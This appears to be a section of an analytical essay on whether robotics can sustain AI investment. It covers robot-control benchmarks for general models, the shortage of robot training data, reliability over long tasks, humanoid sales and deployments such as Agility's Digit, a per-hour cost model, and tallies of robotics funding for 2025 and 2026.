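The research company Artificial Analysis has published more detailed results for a simulated version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that nine general models wrote programs to control the robot while separate software kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, then attempted the tasks in rooms with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of OpenAI's model, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It played a toy piano and worked an abacus without a mistake. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine,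 and the models placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

Scores improved quickly from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 points out of 100, including partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 29.1 in version 5.1 and 57.5 in version 5.2. These gains are the best evidence against ameliakmichael's view that the link between general AI and robots is weak, although her essay allows that a sufficiently capable general model might control robots directly and bypass the robot companies' own path. It is still unclear how much robot training the AI companies put into these versions.

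Direct control is also slow and expensive. When another group, Robocurve, tested Astra on real arms, it took a median of 16.6 minutes to stand three bottles upright, cost $164.34 in computing per attempt, and succeeded five times in ten. Better control software then let the same model send several commands at once and change its speed. It succeeded all ten times, in a median of four minutes and at a cost of $12.72 per attempt, which is still more than any factory would pay for this task.

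### Harder tests

Robots do much worse in other simulated tests. *WorldLeague* (2026) sets 60 tasks and counts a success only if the robot reaches the whole goal without breaking any rules. The best of the 13 systems tested, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded at 13 tasks. In RoboWild, which has 341 tasks, the best model succeeded 13.28% of the time, according to a Minfin columnist who writes about investment in robots. The columnist points out that this figure does not measure how well industrial robots do their usual work, since RoboWild tests general-purpose models on tasks that are new to them.

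In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) broke American jobs down into physical actions, such as tightening a bolt, weighted each action by its economic value and selected 120 activities to simulate. They have built 25 so far, including welding, pouring wine and folding laundry, and call the collection RoboWorld. Even the best general models failed all 25 test tasks, though one reached 32% on an easier subset. The failures are partly a result of the design, because the researchers deliberately looked for tasks that current models could not do. But the activities are much closer to paid work than arranging number tiles is.

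Their work suggests another way AI progress could reach robots. Claude agents built the simulations. One wrote the code for the scene and the physics, and four others looked for errors, such as objects passing through walls. AI-written programs with full access to the simulated world then performed tasks in varied scenes, and the researchers used the recordings to train π0.5, which received only camera images and the robot's joint positions. π0.5 improved substantially. If this carries over to real machines, better coding models will mean more and better training data for robots, even if the robots never run a large language model.

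### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the shortage of robot data in a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that goes into a large language model. Read day and night, that is roughly

100,000 × 8,760 ≈ 876 million hours.

The largest robot datasets are thousands of times smaller than Goldberg's figure. Robbyant used 160,000 hours of data, or about 18 years, for a model that runs on 20 kinds of robot from 17 makers. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real movements. Generalist had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and was adding 10,000 a week. At that pace, it would need nearly 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure, but if it doubled the pace every year, it would need about eleven.

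Comparing hours of robot data with hours of reading shows the scale of the problem, but it probably overstates how much data robots need. An hour of folding shirts is not equivalent to an hour of reading, and a robot model starts with a backbone already trained on web data, so it does not have to learn from scratch what a shirt is.

Companies are trying four main ways to get more data. Each gives up something:

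- Teleoperation records exactly what the robot sensed and did, but every hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time, as well as a robot.
- Video of people is plentiful and cheap, but it contains no robot commands, and a hand is not a gripper. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models became able to use such video as they grew.
- Wearable sensors like those of ACE Robotics add information that a camera misses, but someone still has to wear them and do the work.
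- Simulation can produce almost unlimited practice, and a Chinese company, DexForce, claims accuracy above 99.9% on some precision tasks after six to eight hours of preparation. But simulated contact still differs from real contact, especially when things bend or slip.

An example from JoyIn Technology, also in China, shows the promise and the limits of teaching robots with video. A robot was trying to put headphones into a cupboard it could not reach. After engineers showed it a video of people solving a similar problem, it pushed a box up to the cupboard and tried to stand on it. The robot had apparently picked up the idea from the video, but standing on a box also requires balance.

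Goldberg proposes that companies first combine conventional programming with some machine learning to make a robot good enough to sell, then collect data from it as it works. He has a stake in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which follows it with its parcel-sorting robots. Waymo did something similar with its cars. Companies may therefore have to make money from robots before the robots can become very capable, whereas language models learned from text that was already available.

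### Does more data help?

Language-model developers could justify spending more because they had scaling laws, which predict how much a model's errors will fall as its data and computing power grow. There is now some evidence of similar patterns in robot learning. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu et al., 2024), which used more than 40,000 demonstrations, found that a robot's success with new objects in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in its training data. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people could gather enough varied data in an afternoon to reach about 90% success in new surroundings.

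Physical Intelligence's results fit this. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their data with the most varied tasks, the model became much worse at new tasks, but removing a random 20% hurt it far less. So a thousand hours of data from a thousand homes may be more useful than ten thousand hours from one warehouse. That is encouraging for closing Goldberg's gap, but less encouraging for companies that hope to collect their data from robots doing the same job all day.

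Generalist has reported a scaling law for much larger amounts of data. As it trained its GEN-0 model on more hours, the error in predicting movements on later tasks fell along a power law. In general terms, if *D* is the amount of data, the error is proportional to

*D*^(−*α*).

The exponent *α* determines how much more data is needed to reduce error. If it were 0.3, to take an illustrative value, ten times as much data would halve the error. If a robot's failures followed the same curve, which is uncertain, reducing them from one attempt in five to one in 500 would take more than four million times as much data. Reinforcement learning might remove the last failures with much less data, because the robot can concentrate its practice on whatever it gets wrong.

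### Small errors in long jobs

The last failures matter a great deal, because most jobs have many steps. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing 50 steps is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

If steps succeed or fail independently, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time fails about two in five 50-step jobs. To finish nine in ten, it must get each step right 99.8% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes about 95%. π0.7's 60 to 80% success rate on new tasks is for whole tasks, some of them quite long. But even at 80%, a robot would complete three such tasks in a row only about half the time.

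The calculation is a little too pessimistic, because robots can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a sock. If a robot notices and repairs half its mistakes, it finishes the 50 steps about 78% of the time. Recordings that include mistakes are valuable partly because a model that has seen only perfect demonstrations has had no chance to learn how to recover. But some mistakes cannot be undone. When Artificial Analysis gave nine models a dish and told them it was fragile, seven broke it at least once.

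Telling a good robot from a very good one also takes many trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* shows that if a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, its true success rate could be from 80.5% to 95.9%, with 95% confidence. After 1,030 trials, the range narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. To show with the same confidence that a robot is at least 99% reliable, a developer would need about 300 successes in a row. Many of the results above rest on far fewer trials, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

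Tests have to resemble the place where the robot will work. Understanding Robots gives the example of Fauna Robotics, whose robot could walk on nearly every surface but not on one very rough carpet. Fetch Robotics had tested its warehouse robots in a simulation where workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers did not, which made a large difference to the system's performance.

Companies can avoid some of this by choosing the job carefully. The battery maker CATL says that robots from Spirit AI connect flexible cables at one of its factories with a success rate above 99%. Those robots repeat one short task in the same place many times a day. In two pharmacies in Shanghai, Robbyant's robots put together orders and the staff check them. Both systems are useful, but they are a long way from a robot that can clean an unfamiliar kitchen.

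### Brooks on touch

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data and that more of it will not be enough. Human hands depend on touch. Each has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure and vibration, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from the laboratory of the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in about seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she takes roughly four times as long, although she can see normally and has had a lifetime of practice.

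Videos of people working contain none of this information. Brooks also notes that neural networks succeeded at speech recognition and image labelling partly because engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures in a suitable form, and that there is no comparable tradition of recording touch. He therefore expects that humanoids learning from video will fail to become dexterous, however much investors spend on them. Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for some of the same work.

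The best reply to Brooks's argument is that robots can already do some household tasks without touch. π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions but no touch data, and the robots it controls have simple two-fingered grippers, yet it can peel vegetables, turn a shirt inside out and make a peanut butter sandwich. Many jobs in warehouses and laundries may need no more than that, and Brooks's argument is mainly about robots meant to do everything a person can.

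Another reply is that companies can collect touch data. ACE Robotics already measures how hard workers grip, and a simulator can record the force of every contact. Reinforcement learning might also find movements that work without a fine sense of touch, because the robot learns from its own results instead of copying a person. These hopes are reasonable, but grip strength measurements are far cruder than what a fingertip senses.

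The shirt-folding experiment can support either side. The robot did as well as expert operators, which suggests that the lack of touch did not limit it. But the operators also worked remotely through a pair of grippers, and they failed nearly one time in five at a task most people can do easily with their own hands. If the missing sense of touch contributed to those failures, a robot that learns from the operators will learn their limitations too.

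Artificial Analysis found signs of the same weakness in its simulated humanoid, which had three-fingered hands. Laurente-Ticong reports that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms rather than closing its fingers around it.

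## Humanoid robots at work

The Japanese technology group SoftBank introduced the humanoid robot Pepper in 2014. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, described Pepper as "powered by love", and Alibaba and Foxconn invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the project. Pepper could chat and wave its arms, but it did no work that a shop or a library would keep paying for. By 2021 SoftBank had given up making it. The Financial Times reports that a few Peppers still stand unplugged in Japanese public libraries.

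The newspaper's columnist blames hardware more than software. Every direction a limb can move in needs another motor and more gears, which add weight and cost and eventually break. Batteries have to be light but long-lasting. Better AI solves none of these problems, so the columnist expected it to improve existing machines such as cars first. Waymo's expansion since then fits that forecast.

SoftBank and Foxconn are trying again anyway. Both have invested in Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. Agility joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 5, 2026, which required it to publish its accounts. These accounts are some of the best evidence available on whether humanoids earn money by working, and the strong form of the argument's second step is that they do.

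### Who buys humanoids

Estimates of humanoid sales differ widely, mainly because organisations define "humanoid" differently. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that customers bought about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the robot must also look roughly human and operate by itself in a place designed for people, but it does not need legs. The Federation excludes consumer and military models.

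According to CGTN (2026), the market research firm IDC, which includes smaller robots, counted about 18,000 for the same year, with revenue of about $440 million. The smaller robots probably explain much of the difference. AgiBot of Shanghai, the largest maker on IDC's list, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size.

Sales have since grown very quickly. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites IDC figures of nearly 25,000 robots shipped and more than $740 million in revenue for the first half of 2026. Chinese companies made 95% of the robots, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. For the same period, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a somewhat lower total of just over 22,000, and Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according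 to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

By IDC's count, about 69% of these robots went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres rather than factories. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* describes "robot schools" that the Chinese government set up to train physical AI, which are presumably among these data centres. Counterpoint Research similarly found that entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments, and service jobs such as guiding visitors for about 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%, or about 4,000 robots together.

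Smart Analytics Global disagrees. Its founder, Linda Sui, says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. One possible explanation is that companies in China that rent out dancing robots count as commercial customers, and AgiBot sells many of its smaller robots to that market. The Federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, supports the more cautious counts. She told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for their AI models.

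Makers can still profit from such customers. Unitree has been consistently profitable, according to Counterpoint Research, and its best-selling humanoid is especially popular for research and education. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* cites Unitree's prospectus as showing that humanoids supplied more than half of its revenue in 2025. But a laboratory that buys a robot to develop AI pays for it from an AI budget, which would be among the first to shrink in an AI winter. These sales therefore satisfy the second step of the argument but contribute almost nothing to the fourth, which needs income from outside AI.

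The trend is more encouraging than the current mix of uses. IDC put the share going to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres at 83.8% a year earlier. If that figure is for the first half of 2025, shipments for all other uses rose from fewer than 800 to more than 7,000. A rise that large in one year is hard to dismiss, although some of those robots are probably in pilot projects that will fail.

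### Digit in the warehouse

Digit's longest-running job is in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO runs a warehouse for the clothing brand Spanx. The robot moves plastic boxes called totes between wheeled robots and conveyors, and stacks containers. Agility Robotics (2024) announced the contract that June. GXO rents a "small fleet", according to Automated Warehouse's *Digit humanoid from Agility Robotics gets its first official gig*, but neither company disclosed the number.

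By November 2025 Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* presents this as proof of high-volume, reliable work. The whole fleet has averaged about 270 totes per weekday since the contract began. A person moving one tote a minute would move that many in four and a half hours. The average may understate the robots' later pace, since Agility had to get them running first. The warehouse also may not have had more totes for them to move. Agility has not published an error rate or how often people had to help.

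Da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* reports that Agility's Digit robots have run for more than 65,000 hours across nine sites. That is about what 32 full-time employees work in a year, though Digit took roughly three years to reach it. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, a less authoritative source, could confirm steady use at only two sites by mid-2026. One was a South Carolina factory owned by Schaeffler, a car-parts maker and Agility investor, where Digit worked eight-hour shifts.

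Agility's revenue in 2025 was only $1.8 million, up from $310,000 the year before, and it lost $138.1 million. About 64% of the revenue came from related parties, which are companies or people with a stake in the business. *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026) reports from the company's filings that more than half came from five robots, all bought by one investor, who must have paid at least $178,000 for each. Agility spent about $4.5 million to deliver the robots and services it sold that year, a loss of $2.7 million before any spending on research.

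### Car parts, cables and Optimus

Robots from Figure, a humanoid maker that once worked with OpenAI, picked up sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and placed them in a fixture for welding. In November 2025 Figure said the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts for about 30,000 cars in some 1,250 hours of running time. The company's target was for the robots to load the three parts for each car within an 84-second cycle, place more than 99% of them correctly and need no human help during a shift.

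Figure's totals imply that the robots averaged about 150 seconds per car. They may have spent part of that time waiting for the production line, so the average is weak evidence of their top speed. The accuracy target also leaves room for many mistakes. Misplacing one part in a hundred would have meant 900 misplaced parts over the trial, and each one can stop a line in a car factory. *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026) notes that Figure had not deployed its robots at scale and that former employees had complained of deceptive marketing. IDC put Figure's shipments in the first half of 2026 at a few dozen.

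Spirit AI's cable-connecting robots at CATL have a stronger commercial case. They plug test connectors into high-voltage battery packs, which spares people a dangerous job. CATL claims that the robots succeed more than 99% of the time, work as fast as a skilled employee, and do about three times as much in a day, presumably because they work longer hours. No outsider has confirmed these figures.

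An executive at UBTech, another Chinese maker, gave a more modest estimate in early 2026, saying that its Walker S2 robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. Manufacturers are ordering them anyway. According to Counterpoint Research, UBTech has raised its forecast of Walker S deliveries in 2026 to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000. Some buyers may value the experience of using the robots more than the work the robots do, or expect better software to improve the machines they already own.

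Tesla's Optimus has fallen furthest behind its own schedule. In 2024 Elon Musk expected more than 1,000 of the robots to be working in Tesla's factories the following year. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing significant factory work. That same month he announced that Tesla would stop making two car models and use the factory space in Fremont, California, to build humanoids. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that Musk has also said Tesla could be making a million a year by 2030.

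Other carmakers are moving more slowly. Bieller told Reuters that they were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants. At a McKinsey panel in January 2026, Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said he expected the company's humanoids to start regular factory work around 2028. Forecasts of exponential growth rarely account for the two or three years that, according to Playter, companies often need to get used to having robots around before they order more.

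### One robot against one worker

A robot is worth buying if an hour of its work costs less than an hour of a person's. But a slow robot needs more than an hour to do an hour's worth of human work, and somebody has to help when it gets stuck. The cost of getting one person-hour of work from a robot is

*c* = (*K* + *M* + *qwH*) / (*vH*).

Here *K* is the cost of buying and installing the robot, divided by the years it lasts, and *M* is the yearly cost of maintenance. *H* is the hours the robot runs in a year, and *v* is its speed compared with a person's. *w* is the hourly cost of employing a worker, and *q* is the hours of human help the robot needs for each hour it runs.

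Some evidence supports two of the inputs. Investors and executives told Dotan that humanoids cost $100,000 or more. Ani Kelkar, a partner at McKinsey, estimates that the machine accounts for about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots. Most of the rest pays for installation and safety equipment such as fences. By that ratio, a $100,000 robot would cost about $500,000 to deploy.

The other inputs are assumptions. Suppose that the robot and its installation last five years, that maintenance costs $10,000 a year, and that the robot works two shifts a day, or 4,000 hours a year, at half a person's speed. One person looks after ten robots, and a worker costs $30 an hour including taxes and benefits. The robot then costs

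(100,000 + 10,000 + 12,000) / 2,000 = $61

for each hour of human work it replaces, about twice as much as the worker. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Cost per person-hour of work |
|---|---|
| None | $61 |
| The robot's price falls to $30,000 | $54 |
| The robot is free | $51 |
| The robot wears out in two years, the installation in five | $76 |
| One person looks after only two robots | $85 |
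| The robot works one shift a day | $116 |
| The robot is as fast as a person | $30.50 |
| Installation and safety cost $100,000 instead of $400,000 | $31 |
| The robot is as fast as a person and installation costs $100,000 | $15.50 |

The price of the robot matters little. Even a free one would cost too much if it still needed $400,000 of fences and engineering. Speed matters most, because a faster robot spreads every other cost over more work, and cheaper installation comes next. A full-speed robot with cheap installation would comfortably pay for itself, so the case for humanoids depends on achieving both.

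A robot that works at half a person's speed and needs a helper for half of every hour uses as much labour as it saves, whatever its price. To save labour, *q* must be smaller than *v* in the symbols above. The Federation says that many current humanoids often need teleoperation. With a full-time operator they save no labour, though they might still save money if the operator works in a country with lower wages.

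Kelkar's ratio describes today's robots, many of which are heavy, fast arms that could kill someone. Humanoids weigh much less, and Jacobs notes that they could avoid some of the safety costs, so the $400,000 estimate may be too pessimistic. But a labour cost of $30 an hour is too optimistic for China, where most of the customers are. If a worker there costs $8 an hour, a half-speed robot working two shifts replaces $16,000 of labour a year. A $30,000 humanoid that lasts five years would cost $6,000 a year, leaving $10,000 a year for installation, repairs and supervision.

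### The robots that already pay

Ordinary industrial robots passed this test decades ago. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 and now have 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is about 85 installed for every humanoid in the Federation's count, and the Federation expects another 655,000 installations in 2026. Its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024, they cost about $31,000 each, close to the average price of a humanoid. Factories are evidently willing to pay that much for a machine that does its job quickly and for years.

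Service robots without a human shape are also far ahead of humanoids. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional ones in 2025, and nearly half of them moved goods around warehouses, factories and other workplaces. Even robot dogs do more paid work than humanoids. Ekonomim's *Endüstriyel robotlara yoğun talep* reports IDC's estimate that customers installed more than 19,000 four-legged robots in the first half of 2026 for industrial uses such as inspecting power equipment and factories. That figure excludes robots for research, education and the home, uses that account for much of the humanoid market.

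These machines earn money, but most need little new AI. Mikell Taylor, director of robotics strategy at General Motors, said at the McKinsey panel that technologies about ten years old were ready for car factories, while robots with more modern AI still had "a long way to go". The International Federation of Robotics expects AI to become widely used in traditional industrial robots only in another five to ten years. The situation resembles the 1980s, when robot makers prospered but AI researchers received almost none of the money.

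AI could let robots do more factory work without humanoids. Taylor pointed out that people still do most of the final assembly of cars, such as fitting wiring and interiors, because the parts vary from model to model. If AI lets ordinary robot arms handle that variation, their makers already have the customers, factories and repair engineers needed to sell and maintain them. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's main computer science and AI laboratory, expects specialised robots to take on more work before humanoids do. In McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*, she describes asking a humanoid to water a plant and then to water her friend. It agreed to both, and was about to pour water over his shoes.

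Some robot builders agree with her. Kaan Dogrusoz, a former Apple engineer whose company makes laundry-folding robots for San Francisco laundromats, compared two-legged humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. The comparison leaves room for humanoids to succeed eventually, since smartphones later succeeded with much the same idea. But anyone who needed profits from that idea to pay for something else would have waited more than a decade.

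### The makers' case

Makers of humanoids argue that current figures are a poor basis for judging a product that is improving so quickly. A humanoid can use the same aisles, shelves and tools as a person, so the customer does not have to rebuild the workplace. It can also switch to another job when one runs out, which would keep it busy for more hours.

Agility's next model, Digit 5, addresses several of the costs in the table. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* claims that the robot can work near people without safety barriers, by moving away, stopping or sitting down when somebody comes too close. It can repeatedly lift 50 pounds, 40% more than the old model. It runs for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, whereas the old model had to charge for half as long as it ran. If it has work round the clock, it could run for almost 22 hours a day, up from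 16.

One customer has ordered more than 1,000 of these robots for over $300 million, to be paid over three years, or about $100,000 per robot per year. If the price covers everything except supervision, a robot on two shifts would have to work at 93% of a person's speed to match a $30 hourly wage. At 7,000 hours a year, 58% would be enough. Longer hours could therefore make a fairly slow robot worthwhile, but only in a warehouse that needs the same work done overnight.

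The order depends on Agility meeting its deadlines and delivering the features it has promised. It also seems to account for nearly all of the company's future business, since Agility puts total orders for the new model at "more than $300 million". *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that GXO plans to use Digit at more sites. A repeat order from a customer that has watched the robot work for two years is better evidence of its value than a large first order from a customer that has not.

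The evidence that prices are falling is weaker than it looks. IDC's average price fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later, but its figures for the whole of 2025 imply an average of about $24,000. Unless IDC has revised its counts, the average must have dropped well below $24,000 in the second half of 2025 and then risen again. It therefore probably depends more on the mix of small and large robots than on the cost of making any particular model. Motors and gears should still get cheaper when robots are produced by the tens of thousands, as they have for other machines.

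Forecasts for 2030 range from about 500,000 humanoids a year (Smart Analytics Global) to 1.2 million (Bank of America), with IDC at more than 750,000. At an average price of $20,000, sales of 750,000 humanoids would bring in $15 billion a year, slightly less than industrial robots do now. These forecasts deserve little weight because the same firms disagree on how many humanoids factories bought last spring. Home buyers can already order 1X's Neo for $20,000 or rent it for $500 a month, but the company had delivered none by February 2026, when testers had expected to receive theirs.

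Finally, the makers argue that the data early robots collect will partly justify their cost. AgiBot sells a service for collecting and organising robot data, and Chinese companies use unstaffed pharmacies to train robots as well as to sell goods. This could work if the robots encounter enough variety. But Digit's 65,000 hours are less than a quarter of what Generalist had recorded by late 2025 without a fleet of warehouse humanoids, and Digit spent much of its time moving the same kind of plastic box.

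## The robotics investment boom of 2025 and 2026

Robots can support AI before they make a profit if investors expect profits later, which is the weak form of the argument's second step. Many investors currently do. In the McKinsey newsletter *Emerging ideas for leaders*, Panas and Coggins (2026) put the current market for general-purpose robots at less than $1 billion, although their colleagues think it could reach $370 billion by 2040. By another McKinsey estimate, investors put about $21 billion into general-purpose robotics in the first eight months of 2026. That is more than twenty times the current market, so the investment rests almost entirely on expectations. The fourth step of the argument requires those expectations to survive a loss of confidence in the rest of AI.

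### What the totals count

Published totals for robotics funding in roughly the first half of 2026 range from $19 billion to $56 billion, mainly because each organisation counts different companies. *State of Robotics* (2026), by F-Prime, an American venture capital firm that invests in robotics, leaves out Asia but includes self-driving cars and trucks. PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, covers the whole world. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) divides PitchBook's total into eight segments, including defence, factories and farming, but none for passenger cars.

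HeadTopics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider Japan article, reports PitchBook's newest figures. Crunchbase, another database, has a much lower total, which the Russian business site vc.ru relays. A third database, Dealroom, has a much higher one, which appears in Hannover Messe's *Robotics Is Rolling in Money* (2026). McKinsey's figures, which a Minfin columnist gives, cover only general-purpose robots.

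| Count | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prime | Americas, Europe and Israel, including road vehicles | $22.1 billion | About $50.7 billion to September |
| PitchBook, via HeadTopics | The world, with no segment for passenger cars | $28.7 billion | $33.4 billion to June |
| Crunchbase, via vc.ru | Robotics start-ups | $15 billion | $18.8 billion to June |
| Dealroom, via Hannover Messe | Robotics companies, broadly defined | – | $55.8 billion to early June |
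| McKinsey, via Minfin | General-purpose robotics only | About $9 billion | About $21 billion to August |

Waymo's $16 billion round in February accounts for nearly a third of F-Prime's total for 2026, and it probably explains much of Dealroom's too. F-Prime and PitchBook have also raised their totals for 2025, which were $20.4 billion and $27.7 billion in March 2026, presumably because they learned of more deals. Narrowing the definition of robotics changes the totals most. PitchBook counted less than $2.8 billion for American humanoid companies in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At a Silicon Valley summit, robots fold laundry* (2025). That is about a tenth of PitchBook's worldwide total for all robots.

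Chinese deals are especially hard to reconcile with these totals. The research firm iiMedia counted about $16.4 billion of investment in Chinese "embodied AI" in the first half of 2026, according to City News Service's *Robotic Dreams Get Too Expensive for Investors*. Kyodo News reported that Chinese start-ups in this field raised $14 billion, five times as much as a year earlier, according to 72news.ru's *Глазьев обвинил руководителей IT-компаний в формировании технофашизма* (2026). If either figure is right, Crunchbase's $18.8 billion for robotics leaves between $2 billion and $5 billion for every other country, but the large American and German rounds that vc.ru lists total about $6 billion. Crunchbase must be missing many Chinese deals or using a much narrower definition of robotics.

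All the counts show a steep rise, so the boom is real. But adding these figures together, or comparing one firm's 2025 figure with another's 2026 figure, would be misleading.

### Where the increase came from

Most of the rise came from a small number of very large deals. F-Prime recorded $8.5 billion of investment in 2023 and $20.4 billion in 2025. The total raised in rounds of more than $150 million grew from $3.6 billion to $13.5 billion, over four-fifths of the increase, and there were only 29 such rounds in 2025. Rounds of $50 million to $150 million accounted for the rest. Funding for younger companies, which raise smaller amounts, had hardly changed in five years.

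Two kinds of company attracted more than nine-tenths of the extra money. Investment in defence and security robots rose from about $1 billion to $6.3 billion, and investment in humanoids and robot foundation models rose from $0.3 billion to $6.1 billion. In PitchBook's worldwide count for 2025, defence was the largest segment at $8 billion. According to Javaheri, $6.2 billion of this went to drones and other uncrewed aircraft, which therefore account for much of the robotics boom.

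Funding for road vehicles causes large swings in the yearly totals. By F-Prime's count, it was $8.4 billion in 2024, two-thirds of it for Waymo, and only about $1 billion in 2025. In 2026, Waymo alone raised $16 billion in one round. Other large rounds that year include $5 billion for the weapons maker Anduril, $1.75 billion for Saronic, which builds uncrewed ships, $1.4 billion for Skild AI, up to $1.4 billion for the German company Neura Robotics and about $1 billion for Physical Intelligence. If F-Prime counted all six rounds, they make up about half of its 2026 total to September.

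A few companies account for much of the boom, but not all of it. Without Waymo, F-Prime's total would still be about $35 billion in nine months, well above its total for all of 2025. Without Anduril and Saronic, PitchBook's total for the first half of 2026 would be about $27 billion, close to its figure for all of 2025. Some companies failed despite the boom, and F-Prime lists a dozen shutdowns and insolvencies in 2025, including those of the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several farm-robot companies.

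### Fisher's warning

Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, argued in November 2025 that robotics would suffer if the AI bubble burst. Promoters have promised that AI can solve everything, and if it disappoints people, he expects governments, companies and the public to lose confidence in robots as well. This is the reverse of Stuart Sutherland's complaint in 1973 that the stigma of robots was spreading to the rest of AI. Fisher also thinks the fashion for calling robots "physical AI" does harm even while the boom lasts, because it leads people to see robotics as a branch of AI.

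Fisher also has a technical reason for keeping the fields apart. A machine-learning model depends on patterns in its training data, and its developers rarely know how well that data represents the situations the model will encounter, so they can give only a probability that its output is correct. Fisher thinks this is not good enough for a robot that could hurt someone. He wants symbolic programs, whose explicit rules engineers can check, to make every critical decision. Waymo similarly has a separate system check the path its neural network generates, but the network still does most of the driving.

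Fisher's other proposals are mostly about how people describe robots and who is responsible for them. He wants the British government to state that robotics and AI are linked but distinct, since robots also need software for control, fault diagnosis and finding their position, none of which has to be AI. He thinks roboticists should use measured language and talk about visible benefits, such as surgery and sewer repair. He also wants the government to plan how to retrain AI specialists and reuse their computers if there is a crash, although he admits that reusing the computers may be difficult.

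Parts of Fisher's case are now outdated. He wrote that the practical uses of data-driven AI appeared limited to recognising and generating patterns, but within a year general models were writing programs that controlled robots. His warning about a shared label does not depend on that claim, and changing the label would take very little effort.

Insulating robotics from an AI winter would weaken the argument that robots can delay one. If sponsors kept funding robots because they saw that robots did not need machine learning, that funding would do little for machine learning. Only retraining might help, by giving some AI researchers work in robotics until money for their own field returned.

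### Investors in common

A slump could spread more directly through shared owners than through a shared label. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, led Skild AI's $1.4 billion round. Thrive Capital, another major OpenAI backer, co-led Anduril's round with Andreessen Horowitz. According to HeadTopics, Situational Awareness, a fund built around bets on AI, co-led Physical Intelligence's round in May. Alphabet's CapitalG led the company's previous round, which raised $600 million in November 2025. Nvidia has invested in Skild AI and Neura.

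An investor that loses heavily on language models may have to stop making risky investments, even if its robot companies are doing well. SoftBank, which has a very large stake in OpenAI, had agreed to pay $5.4 billion for a long-established maker of factory robots, the robot division of the Swiss engineering group ABB. According to *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics* (Wessling, 2026), the Chinese authorities stopped the deal because they were concerned that robot data would be sent abroad to train AI models.

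Other backers depend less on AI. Neura's backers include the European Investment Bank and the car-parts makers Bosch and Schaeffler, and Mercedes-Benz has invested in the humanoid maker Apptronik. Manufacturers like these may want robots for their own plants, which could give them reason to keep investing after financial investors left. They probably wouldn't replace an investor like SoftBank, since few of them invest in start-ups on that scale.

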